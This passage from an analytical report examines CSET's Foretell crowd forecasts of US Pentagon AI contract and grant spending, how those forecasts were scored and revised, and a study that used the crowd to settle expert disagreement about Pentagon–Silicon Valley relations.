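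Foretell used a simpler rule for grants. It counted any grant in Dimensions, Digital Science's research database, whose abstract mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2020). Anyone with access to the database could repeat the count, which is an advantage over Bloomberg Government's classification. But a chemistry project that used machine learning for one step would count at its full value if the abstract mentioned it. The rule would also miss a project on neural networks for steering drones if its abstract used neither phrase. The measure also leans towards university research. In a later study using the same database, CSET found that about 76 percent of all federal grants between 2017 and May 2023 went to academic recipients and about 9 percent to industry,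 although Pentagon agencies gave industry more than other agencies did.

Neither question could cover classified work. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) point out that the Pentagon's intelligence bodies may keep some or all of their AI spending secret. They also say AI spending is hard to define, because AI is a general-purpose technology that the military is adding to many kinds of systems. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". That covers much besides AI, including the drones themselves, but not AI that predicts when equipment will need repair or automates office work.

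Published totals therefore vary widely. The Pentagon put its own AI request for fiscal 2025 at $1.8 billion, the same as the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* searched the budget documents for keywords and found $20.9 billion, almost 12 times as much. Deltek, a market research firm, was presumably counting whole programmes in which AI played some part. It also found that AI research budgets were falling, whereas the Pentagon's total was flat.

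Foretell's questions covered a fairly narrow part of Pentagon AI spending. The Cipher Brief, citing the Congressional Research Service, reported that the Pentagon proposed investing $2.5 billion in unclassified AI in fiscal 2021. Foretell counted roughly $500 million in contracts and grants for the second half of 2020, or about $1 billion a year at the same pace. That is about two-fifths of the proposal, though comparing money awarded with money requested may not be meaningful.

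### Forecasts and answers for late 2020

The contracts question opened on 3 August 2020 and received 109 forecasts from 83 people before it closed on 7 December. It had five possible answers, and its Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome for all five. The score therefore ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Research contracts, July to December 2020 | Crowd's final forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
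|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $200 million | 3% | 0 | 0.0009 |
| $200–300 million | 7% | 0 | 0.0049 |
| $300–400 million | 22% | 0 | 0.0484 |
| $400–500 million | 35% | 1 | 0.4225 |
| More than $500 million | 33% | 0 | 0.1089 |
| **Total** | | | **0.5856** |

The crowd's score was therefore about 0.59, which is better than the 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80 that a forecaster would have scored by giving each band 20 percent. The crowd gave the correct band the highest probability, but it thought spending above $500 million was almost as likely.

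This way of scoring is slightly too harsh on the crowd because it ignores the order of the bands. It penalizes the 33 percent on the band just above the correct one as much as it would have penalized 33 percent on the lowest band. Another method treats each of the four boundaries as a yes/no question. The crowd gave a 3 percent chance of spending below $200 million, 10 percent of $300 million or less, 32 percent of $400 million or less and 67 percent of $500 million or less. The correct answers were no, no, no and yes, so the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.06, compared with 0.15 for equal odds on all five bands. This suggests the crowd had a fair idea of the rough amount but a much weaker idea of the exact band. However, equal odds are a low standard, and this is a single question.

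The crowd did worse on grants. Its mean forecast was $94.6 million, while the recorded value was $41.3 million, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021). The page gives 30 September as the end of the 2020 period, apparently by mistake, since the original question ran to the end of December and has the same answer, rounded to $41 million.

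Foretell warned forecasters that in June 2020 the database held only $7.1 million of Pentagon AI grants for the year up to 27 May. Either grants had fallen sharply or the records were arriving late, and Foretell left the half-year off its graph. A forecaster who blamed late records would have kept the estimate high. That was a reasonable judgement about how much the Pentagon was awarding, but the question would be resolved using whatever the database contained when CSET received it.

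### The test on 16 metrics

On 23 March 2021, Foretell published a comparison of its crowd's forecasts with the statistical projections for the first 16 metrics to resolve. It measured the errors of both on the trend-departure scale and called a metric a tie if the errors differed by less than 0.1.

The post survives in two versions with different results, one on CSET's website and another in the archive of the Foretell platform.

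| | CSET website | Platform copy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's mean error | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Projection's mean error | 0.56 (0.55 further down) | 0.54 |
| Crowd closer | 8 metrics | 9 metrics |
| Projection closer | 3 metrics | 2 metrics |
| Ties | 5 metrics | 5 metrics |
| Pentagon AI contracts | Below projection | Above projection |

The platform copy, also by CSET, has the results for each metric. In the table below, the crowd's lead is the projection's error minus the crowd's error. The projection's error is how far the actual value was from the projection.

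| Metric | Crowd's forecast departure | Actual departure | Crowd error | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote software engineering jobs | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| News articles on AI, privacy and security | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chinese nationals' share of O-1 visas | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| AI publications relative to job postings | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable American views of China | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
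| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| US-China trade | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Pentagon AI contracts | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jobs requiring machine learning | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Revenue of the largest technology companies | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pentagon AI grants | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Funding for facial recognition companies | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Negative coverage of facial recognition | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
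| Funding for start-ups | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Funding for private technology companies | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Share of papers on computer vision | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

CSET rounded the entries, so some errors differ by 0.1 from what the departures imply. It also printed a projection error of 0.5 for the ratio of publications to job postings. That error should be 0.9, because the actual departure was −0.9 and the published average of 0.54 can be reproduced only with 0.9.

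About a third of the crowd's lead comes from one metric, remote jobs, which contributes 1.5 of the 4.4 total in the table's last column. News articles on privacy and security contribute another 0.8, so the two metrics together account for just over half the lead. Without remote jobs, the averages are about 0.47 for the projection and 0.28 for the crowd, which reduces the crowd's lead from 0.26 to 0.19.

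The remote jobs metric was not a demanding test. Every forecaster in 2020 knew that offices had closed, while the projection was based only on old figures, so the comparison was likely to favour the crowd. The crowd also judged the size of the jump very well, with an error of 0.1, but we can't infer from this how it would do in a calmer year.

CSET called the crowd's advantage significant but did not report a statistical test. The wins and losses allow a rough one. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, each of the 11 metrics that did not end in a tie would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 7 percent of the time. For the 8 to 3 split on CSET's website, the figure is 23 percent. This test ignores the size of the wins. It also treats the metrics as independent, which makes the evidence for the crowd look stronger than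 it is, because the pandemic was moving several of them at once.

CSET urged caution because the sample was small, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions had stayed open into the forecast period, so forecasters could have looked at early data. Where this seemed a serious risk, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast from an earlier date and found no material difference. It also promised to close future questions before the forecast period begins.

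The grants result shows a weakness in the error measure. The crowd's forecast was more than double the recorded value, yet its error was just 0.3, the same as on US-China trade, where the crowd was only 9 percent too low. Grant spending had been erratic, so its interval was very wide. If a miss of $53 million counts as 0.3, the interval must have been around $180 million, about twice the forecast itself. The projection gave forecasters almost no information about grants, but the crowd still got a respectable score by simply agreeing with it.

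### Why the contracts result changed

On its website, CSET reported that the crowd had expected Pentagon spending on contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but both were below it. CSET counted these among the crowd's biggest misses and considered such errors informative because they "highlight where conventional wisdom is wrong". The platform copy omits the Pentagon from this passage. There, spending on contracts is described as above the projection, the crowd's forecast as closer to the outcome than the projection was, and facial recognition is the only remaining example of mistaken conventional wisdom.

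In early April 2021, Foretell's page for the follow-up question still listed the answer for late 2020 as $302.8 million. The mean crowd forecast had been $441 million, and the page described this as the crowd's biggest miss to date. But when Foretell officially resolved the late-2020 question on 26 April, the answer was between $400 million and $500 million, at least $97 million (32 percent) higher than the earlier figure. Foretell later removed the remark about the biggest miss.

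This revision seems to account for the whole difference between the two versions of the test. The crowd's mean error fell by 0.06, or about 1.0 in total over 16 metrics. If all of that change was in contracts, the crowd's error there was originally about 1.2 instead of 0.2. The projection's total error fell by 0.2 or 0.3, which would put the original contracts figure 0.6 or 0.7 below the projection. The crowd's forecast was 0.5 above the projection, so its original error would have been 1.1 or 1.2, consistent with the first estimate. The count of wins also fits, because exactly one metric changed from a win for the projection to a win for the crowd.

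Late reporting is the most likely reason the total grew, though this is an inference, as neither version of the post explains the change. Contracts can take up to 90 days to appear in the federal procurement database, so a March count of spending up to 31 December would have missed some. A forecaster's score page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site lists the question as having ended on 1 April 2021, just after the 90 days ended. Foretell then allowed for this delay in the rules of the follow-up question, which was to resolve on the data available on 1 April 2022. Bloomberg Government might also have moved some contracts into its AI market, and Foretell warned forecasters that its data suppliers sometimes revised past figures.

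If the answer had been $302.8 million, the correct band would have been $300–400 million, to which the crowd gave 22 percent. Its Brier score would have been about 0.85, worse than the 0.80 from giving every band equal odds. The difference between that poor score and the decent one the crowd received was due to the delayed paperwork.

The revised figures also change which scenario the data support. The brief had treated the crowd's average of 0.2 as a sign of rising Pentagon investment. On the figures CSET used in March, both measures were below trend, which the brief would have counted as evidence for Virtually Integrated. The revised departures from trend, 0.4 and −0.3, average 0.05, which supports none of the scenarios. A government analyst who relied on the March figures would have changed the odds of the three scenarios in the wrong direction, or at least without good reason.

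### The voided questions for 2021

On 14 January 2021, Foretell opened new versions of both questions for July to December of that year. It closed them just before the period began, as CSET had promised, but neither resolved. The contracts question ended with an administrator's note, "Lost access to BGOV data", in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021). Foretell had based the question on the AI market in Bloomberg Government's private commercial classification, and the question could not be answered without access to it. The public procurement database still existed, but it had no equivalent category.

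Foretell voided the grants question because "back-filled data" had undermined its integrity. The administrator's note gives no further details, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose the database shows $40 million for the last half-year when forecasters look at the graph, and a year later it shows $80 million for the same half-year. A forecaster who expected no change would have answered $40 million and been badly wrong, even if spending had stayed the same. The projection would also start too low, as would the bands if staff had chosen them to fit the old graph. The same problem ended another question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. government spend on surveillance-related AI grants* (2020), which used the same database for a still smaller category. The government had spent only $1.1 million on such grants in the first third of the year in question,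 so a few late entries could have greatly changed the answer.

Foretell had tried to guard against revisions. For both 2021 questions, it saved a copy of the data on the day of publication and said it would notify forecasters of any substantial change. The contracts question also had a fixed date for reading the final figure, but the grants question was to resolve whenever CSET received data up to the end of December 2021, so its result depended partly on when the data arrived.

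Voiding the questions was probably the right decision once the historical data had changed, since any score would have depended on luck with the database. But it wasted a lot of work, as 92 people had forecast on contracts and 114 on grants by early April 2021. Foretell had told the grants forecasters that the previous figure was $41.3 million, but they gave only a 35 percent chance to a result of $70 million or less. Perhaps they distrusted that figure or expected a recovery after a bad year. If the question had resolved on clean data, it would have shown whether they were right to discount the previous figure. Because the questions were voided, the crowd's record on these two measures covers a single half-year.

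### What later contract counts add

The crowd expected Pentagon spending on AI to grow, and over the following years it did. The best-known public count comes from a series of reports by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and compares the results with those of two earlier reports, including *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024).

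| Count | Contracts starting | Money obligated | Potential value | Pentagon share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

Obligations are the money the government has committed to pay, while potential value is what the contracts would be worth if the government took up every option and placed every order they allow. Between the first and last counts, obligations grew about 28-fold and potential value about 259-fold. The 2026 count has nearly $13 of potential value for every dollar obligated, so quoting the $91.8 billion in potential value as spending overstates spending many times over.

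Fortune (2024) gives the example of a contract with the software company Palantir that lets the Pentagon place orders over time. The only current order was for a $70 million new interface for Maven, a military system that uses AI to help find targets. The Pentagon had another 83 active contracts of this type for generative AI.

The three periods also differ in length, which distorts the growth rates. Denford and colleagues report a 966 percent rise in obligations between the last two counts, but the 2026 count covers about 30 months and the 2024 count about 20. Obligations per month were roughly $4 million in the first period, $34 million in the second and $240 million in the third, so the last increase was about sevenfold rather than nearly elevenfold, which is still very large. Their contract numbers are harder to use because they attribute 657 contracts to the Pentagon in 2024, while their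 dataset for that year has only 489 for the whole government. The Pentagon figure may include contracts from the earlier count.

In Foretell's own data, Bloomberg Government found more than $400 million of Pentagon research contracts in six months of 2020. The first Brookings count was only $261 million for the entire federal government over more than five years, including those six months. The Brookings method misses AI contracts whose descriptions don't use the term, and there must have been many of them in 2020. If officials have since become more willing to write "AI" in descriptions, part of the growth in the table comes from labelling. That probably doesn't explain most of the 28-fold rise, but the Brookings figures can't supply Foretell's missing 2021 answer.

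Foretell's question, limited to contracts with a research code, might have missed much of the spending that the scenarios were about anyway, and a growing share of it as the Pentagon moved from studying AI to buying it. In Brookings' first count, nearly all the money was in professional and technical services, the industry category that includes research, and the analysts saw this as a sign of an immature market. The potential value of contracts in the information category, which covers software publishing and data services, later rose from $5 million to $2.2 billion, overtaking the $1.9 billion in professional and technical services.

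The distinction between potential value and money obligated also matters for newer questions. Metaculus' *What will be the total US public spending on AI-related contracts* (2025) opened in July 2025 and concerns spending in 2029. Five forecasters produced an estimate of $78.2 billion. The title does not specify whether potential value or money obligated counts. At the pace of the 2026 Brookings count, the government was signing contracts with a potential value of about $37 billion a year and obligating about $2.9 billion. If a forecaster was counting potential value, the estimate meant that the annual total would roughly double by 2029, but if they were counting money obligated, it would grow to about 27 times its level.

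## Using the crowd to settle expert disagreement about the Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET's loss of access to Bloomberg Government also damaged a more ambitious project. In 2021 Foretell used crowd forecasts to judge between experts who disagreed about whether relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would improve. Page (2021) argued in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* that policymakers cannot tell from a forecast alone, such as a 7 percent chance of conflict in the South China Sea, whether to worry more or less than before. If they have already written down their own estimate of 20 percent, the forecast gives them a reason to reconsider.

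The Pentagon had been courting technology companies since 2015, when it set up the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and news reports described a clash of cultures. In 2021 experts still disagreed about how serious the rift was, what had caused it and whether it was closing.

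### Seventeen experts and 19 metrics

CSET looked for people who knew the subject and held differing views on it. Participants included Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril; and employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two participants worked at CSET. Some people took part only in the interviews and some only in the survey, which 17 people completed.

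In the interviews, CSET asked what a better or worse relationship would look like. It also asked people to imagine that, five years from now, relations had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. CSET used the answers to derive two outcome measures of the relationship, transactions (contracts between the two sides) and personnel (the Pentagon's access to technical talent), and six factors that might change it. It then chose 19 metrics to represent the factors and outcome measures.

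The table gives the share of experts who thought an increase in each factor would improve or worsen relations. The others expected no effect.

| Factor | Improve | Worsen | One of its metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military aggression | 82% | 0% | Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft |
| Chinese technology | 71% | 0% | Chinese-authored top AI papers relative to American ones |
| Strength of the US technology sector | 24% | 29% | Revenue of the five largest companies |
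| Distrust of the military and government | 12% | 65% | Americans with low confidence in the military |
| US political polarization | 0% | 65% | How much warmer voters feel towards their own party |
| Silicon Valley protests | 0% | 76% | Chance of an employee protest within a year |

Ten of the 17 experts expected the relationship to improve over the next five years. Five expected it to stay the same and two expected it to worsen, and Page grouped these seven together. The ten can be called optimists and the seven pessimists, although most of the seven expected no change.

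For trends with enough past data, the experts chose one of five percentile bands of the kind of projection that Foretell used for trend departures. For example, "on trend" ran from the 35th to the 65th percentile, and "above trend" from the 65th to the 90th. Page averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands, so if one expert chose "on trend" (midpoint 50) and another chose "above trend" (midpoint 78), their combined forecast was the 64th percentile. For events such as a clash in the South China Sea, the experts gave a probability.

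Foretell published questions on the metrics between 17 August and 8 September 2021. Many were rolling questions, whose forecast window moves forward at fixed dates. By 4 November, when Page collected the data for the study, 382 forecasters had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

### Forecast disagreement and factor disagreement

People who disagree about the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley may disagree about what will happen, such as whether the Chinese navy will fire on a foreign ship. Page called this a forecast disagreement. They may also expect the same event but disagree about how it would affect the relationship, which Page called a factor disagreement. For example, two people may both expect technology companies to earn record revenue, but one thinks rich companies will have more to offer the Pentagon, while the other thinks they will no longer need its money.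 The distinction is useful because only a forecast disagreement has an answer that a crowd can predict and a platform can later check.

The experts largely agreed about how the factors would affect relations, except for the strength of the US technology sector. Four thought a stronger sector would improve relations, five thought it would worsen them, and eight expected no effect. All four who expected an improvement were optimists. Page gives a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between the optimists and the pessimists. If the two groups held the same views, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

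CSET also asked what would happen if each factor decreased, and the answers were not simply the reverse (Page and Aiken 2021, *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*). Although 82 percent thought more Chinese aggression would improve relations, only 35 percent thought less aggression would worsen them, and 59 percent expected no effect. Nearly half thought a weaker technology sector would improve relations, perhaps because struggling companies would want government contracts.

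Page used only the answers about increases, writing that the answers about decreases generally mirrored them. This affects how to interpret the crowd's forecast of less Chinese aggression than the experts expected. Page counted that forecast as bad news for the relationship, but most of the experts thought a decline in aggression would make no difference.

### Where the crowd sided with the pessimists

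The optimists and pessimists made significantly different forecasts on three metrics. The correlation in the last column runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the people who made higher forecasts were also more hopeful about the relationship.

| Metric | Optimists | Pessimists | Crowd | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% | −0.5 |
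| Revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, year to mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | 0.5 |
| Pentagon contracts with the same five companies, year to mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.7 |

On all three, the crowd was closer to the pessimists. Page also wrote that the crowd was closer to them more often overall, but the study's appendix does not support this. It gives separate averages for the optimists and pessimists on 13 metrics, and the crowd was closer to the pessimists on five and to the optimists on seven, with one too close to call. Some of the seven mean little, because the two groups' averages were nearly identical and the crowd's was far from both. But the crowd was clearly closer to the optimists on the chance of an employee protest against Pentagon work, which the crowd put at 25 percent, the optimists at 38 and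 the pessimists at 56.

In August, Page and Aiken listed the experts' forecast for distrust of the military as 19 percent. That figure apparently referred to a Pew Research Center survey, which was the basis of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of U.S. residents who don't trust the U.S* (2021). By December the forecast was 29 percent and referred to a Gallup poll with different wording. Foretell had opened the Gallup version of the question on 2 September, after the August results came out. CSET may have asked the experts again, but Page did not explain the change.

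### How the forecasts turned out

Four of the metrics can be checked against official or company data.

| Metric | Experts | Crowd, November 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the five companies, year to mid-2024 | $2.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft, fiscal 2023 | 595 | 599 | 479 |
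| Defense Innovation Unit transitions, fiscal 2023 | 14.8 | 19.6 | 10 |

The crowd was closer on revenue and confidence, the experts were closer on the Defense Innovation Unit, and the two were almost tied on scrambles. All the forecasts missed by a wide margin, and on each metric both groups missed in the same direction. Assuming that each metric would stay at its latest annual figure would have matched the crowd on confidence and beaten both groups on the other three.

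The revenue figure is the sum of the companies' published results for the four quarters to June 2024: $604 billion for Amazon, $386 billion for Apple, $328 billion for Alphabet, $245 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta (formerly Facebook). Alphabet (2024) reported revenue of $165.3 billion for the first half of that year, 14 percent more than a year earlier. The five companies took in about $1.28 trillion in the year to June 2021. They needed to grow by about 22 percent a year to reach the crowd's forecast, but their growth averaged about 10 percent a year.

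Foretell's forecasters had earlier made the opposite mistake. They had expected revenue of $551 billion for the first half of 2021, although the companies had already taken in $631 billion in the previous half-year, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2021). Revenue had grown faster during the pandemic than they forecast, and they may have overcorrected. By August 2022 the crowd had cut its forecast for the year to mid-2024 to $1.94 trillion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021). That was much closer, but it came a year after the experts had answered. The crowd's 80 percent range, from $1.36 trillion to $3.34 trillion, was also so wide that the actual figure was very likely to fall within it.

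On confidence in the military, the crowd simply repeated the latest poll. Gallup's *Military and National Defense* shows that 31 percent of Americans had "some" or "very little" confidence in 2021. That share rose to 34 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2023, before falling to 38 percent in 2024. Many forecasters had said that the August 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan might lower confidence, but the crowd forecast hardly reflected this. The crowd did better on public concern about how the government uses personal data. It expected 69 percent of Americans to be concerned in 2023, and Pew found that 71 percent were.

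Scrambles numbered 458 in fiscal year 2020, the most recent figure available in 2021, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2024)* (2025). The count jumped to 722 the next year, then fell every year to 366 in fiscal 2025, according to the ministry's *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble (FY2025)* (2026). The crowd followed the jump, raising its forecast for fiscal 2023 from 599 to 705 by April 2022, further from the eventual 479, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Japanese Air Force responses to threats* (2021).

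Even a perfect forecast of scrambles would have been weak evidence of Chinese aggression, the factor they represented. *The Sky's the Limit*, published by AMTI, a project that monitors maritime Asia, describes a dramatic increase in Chinese military flights near Taiwan over four years, at a time when Japan was reporting its fewest scrambles in a decade. The count also depends on how often Japan decides to send up fighters.

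The Defense Innovation Unit counts a transition when a company's successful prototype leads to a production or service contract with the government. The number of transitions is small and varies widely from year to year. Inside Defense reported eight in fiscal 2021 and 17 in fiscal 2022. Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024) reported ten in fiscal 2023, including the largest award the unit had enabled, a contract worth up to $350 million for small underwater drones.

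Other counts from the same year suggest the Defense Innovation Unit was growing. Its *FY 2023 Annual Report* lists 1,768 proposals from companies, up 8 percent, and 90 prototype contracts, up from 81. If CSET had chosen either count as its metric, the year would have looked like progress. The unit has since had trouble choosing its own measures. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that it set performance goals with numerical targets and dates, and in May 2025 the unit was still setting up a working group to do so.

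### Metrics that can no longer be checked

Three of the five metrics for the relationship itself relied on data from Bloomberg Government: the combined annual dollar amount of the five companies' Pentagon contracts, the share of Pentagon research subcontracts that went to Northern California, and the share of Carnegie Mellon computer science graduates who joined a company with a Pentagon contract. The contracts question had shown the largest split between optimists and pessimists, but an administrator voided it once the data were no longer available, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021).

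Someone could in principle rebuild the contract totals from the public federal records that Bloomberg Government used. Searching for five companies and their subsidiaries is easier than deciding which contracts are for AI. But the totals would cover only money obligated in recorded transactions, which came to $878 million in the year to March 2021. Gonzalez, in a paper for Brown University's Watson Institute, cites an estimate that US military and intelligence agencies awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet at least $28 billion between 2018 and 2022, or about $5.6 billion a year, and thinks the true value is probably much higher. The two figures cover different agencies and kinds of award, but the gap suggests that CSET's metric missed much of the business between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

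The only outcome measure besides transitions at the Defense Innovation Unit was the share of highly cited American AI papers with Pentagon funding. The experts expected the share to continue its long decline, to 3.5 percent in 2023, while the crowd expected it to hold at about 5.6 percent. Only the first year, 2021, has an official answer. The share was 4.4 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021), so the decline had not yet stopped.

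### Did the relationship improve?

The experts' five-year period ended in 2026. The relationship improved by the definition in CSET's survey, which was more exchange of information, technology and talent between the Pentagon and companies that do not depend on it for their business.

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which it had made after the protests of 2018. That July the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Defense Innovation Unit also gained influence, and it has reported directly to the secretary of defense since April 2023. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. But that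 dispute was about contract terms, whereas officials in 2018 had worried that companies would be reluctant to work with the Pentagon at all.

CSET set no rule in advance for deciding whether the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley had improved, so anyone judging it now can choose events that fit their conclusion. The rift may also have been smaller from the start than people thought. Jack Poulson, one of the 17 experts, leads Tech Inquiry, which found "not a systemic divide" but a range of attitudes to government contracts. Of the well-known companies it examined, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter appeared to be avoiding major military and law-enforcement work.

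If the relationship did improve, the ten optimists were right overall, even though the crowd sided with the pessimists on the three metrics that most divided the experts. The outcomes supported the crowd on two of those metrics, since revenue was lower and distrust higher than the optimists had expected. Most of the experts had said more distrust of the military and government would harm the relationship. Distrust of the military rose by more than either group expected, but technology companies still took on more military work.

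### How much weight the crowd's answer deserves

Using a crowd to settle a disagreement between experts is most useful when one side is roughly right. The optimists expected 28 percent of Americans to have low confidence in the military and the pessimists expected 31 percent. The actual figure was 38 percent. For revenue, the optimists forecast $2.6 trillion and the pessimists $2.3 trillion, but the actual figure was $1.7 trillion. The crowd chose the better forecast both times, but experts who moved to its position would still have been badly wrong.

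It is also doubtful that all three splits between the optimists and pessimists were real. If the two groups did not differ, 19 independent tests would produce about one significant result on average, and three or more about 7 percent of the time. Page reported no correction for running multiple tests. With 17 people, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the correlations of 0.5 for confidence and revenue are barely significant.

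The correlation of 0.7 for Pentagon contracts is much stronger, but it does little to explain why people were optimistic about the relationship. CSET had defined a better relationship partly by the number of contracts, so people who expected the relationship to improve naturally expected more contracts.

The revenue result has a different weakness. The optimists expected higher revenue, but only four of the ten thought a stronger technology sector would help the relationship, so a lower forecast from the crowd should not have changed the other six's minds. Some people may be more hopeful about American institutions and therefore give more optimistic answers to every question. The experts could test this by asking themselves how their view of the relationship would change if the other side's forecasts were right, as Page suggested, but the study did not report any answers.

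Page advised the experts to adjust their views towards the crowd's, and to adjust more if they trusted the crowd and were less sure of themselves. This advice depends on this crowd being more accurate than these experts, which nobody had shown. CSET's earlier test on 16 metrics had compared the crowd with statistical projections, and the four outcomes above do not show that either group was more accurate.

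The crowd also had more recent information. The experts had answered by mid-August, before new data showed that funding for private technology companies had jumped 25 percent in one quarter. The crowd, which saw the new data, forecast that annual funding would be $239 billion in mid-2024, while the experts forecast $183 billion. Page acknowledged that the new data probably explained the crowd's higher forecast.

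Some evidence from the short-term questions favours the crowd. The experts gave a 16 percent chance that China would seize an island or reef held by Taiwan in the South China Sea within six months, and the crowd gave 8 percent. China did not, so the crowd had the better Brier score, 0.006 against 0.026 for the experts. The experts' forecasts of the chance that China would fire on a foreign ship in the same waters ranged from 1 to 71 percent. Page's advice to adjust is most persuasive for an expert who gave 71 percent, far above the forecasts of the crowd and most of the other experts.

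The study also left out causes that several of the experts considered critical, such as AI regulation, the Pentagon's culture and the obstacles facing companies new to defence work, because CSET found them hard to measure. This is a serious gap, because the crowd could help settle disagreements only about causes for which data existed. Page accepted the limitation and recommended combining the numbers with qualitative methods such as scenario planning.

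Page also argued that people who distrust the crowd would still benefit from writing down their own forecasts. Once something has happened, people tend to feel that they expected it, and a record prevents this. The jump in private funding was an early example from the study, as it was well above every expert's forecast. The fall in confidence in the military should have been another, but Foretell's Gallup question had closed by then. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of U.S. residents with "very little" or "some* (2021), an administrator voided the question and forecasting ended in January 2022, the month the platform moved to Maryland. The long-range questions on revenue, scrambles and the Defense Innovation Unit also ended that year, and their pages are still marked as awaiting resolution. The platform never used its record of forecasts to point out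 what had surprised the experts.

### Conditional forecasts

Page thought conditional forecasts were the best way to extend the method. Suppose officials disagree about whether to simplify contracts for start-ups. The crowd could forecast how many prototypes the Defense Innovation Unit would take into production next year if the Pentagon adopted the change, and how many if it did not. If the forecasts were 20 and 14, the crowd would in effect be crediting the change with six more prototypes. The officials could make the same forecasts, which would show whether they disagreed about the change's effects or only about how much those effects mattered. They would also have a record to learn from.

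Conditional questions could also turn part of a disagreement about a factor into something a crowd can forecast. The experts who disagree about whether a rich technology sector is good for the Pentagon could forecast the five companies' military contracts twice, first assuming that their revenue stays below $2 trillion and then assuming that it rises above that.

Only one of the conditions can come true, so the platform has to void the forecast for the other. It can therefore never directly check the difference between the two forecasts, which is what policymakers want to know. The difference may also have causes other than the policy. A Pentagon that simplifies its contracts probably has leaders who are keen to buy from start-ups, and they might have bought more anyway. Forecasters who take this into account will correctly give a higher number for the case where the policy goes ahead, even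 if they think the policy has no effect.

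## Questions on autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

One of the 19 metrics in Page's study of the Pentagon and Silicon Valley was the chance that the US military would kill someone with an autonomous drone and admit it. Such questions are harder to settle than questions about budgets or visas because armed forces keep new weapons secret and outsiders often disagree about what a drone did. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, so people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether a person or a machine chose the target.

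### Foretell's question on a lethal drone

On 24 August 2021, Foretell opened a question on whether the US military would acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify a human target and attack it with lethal force in the next four quarters. Under the rules in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify* (2021), the drone had to meet the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It also had to operate autonomously during the attack, so a strike by a human pilot would not count even if the drone had an autonomous mode.

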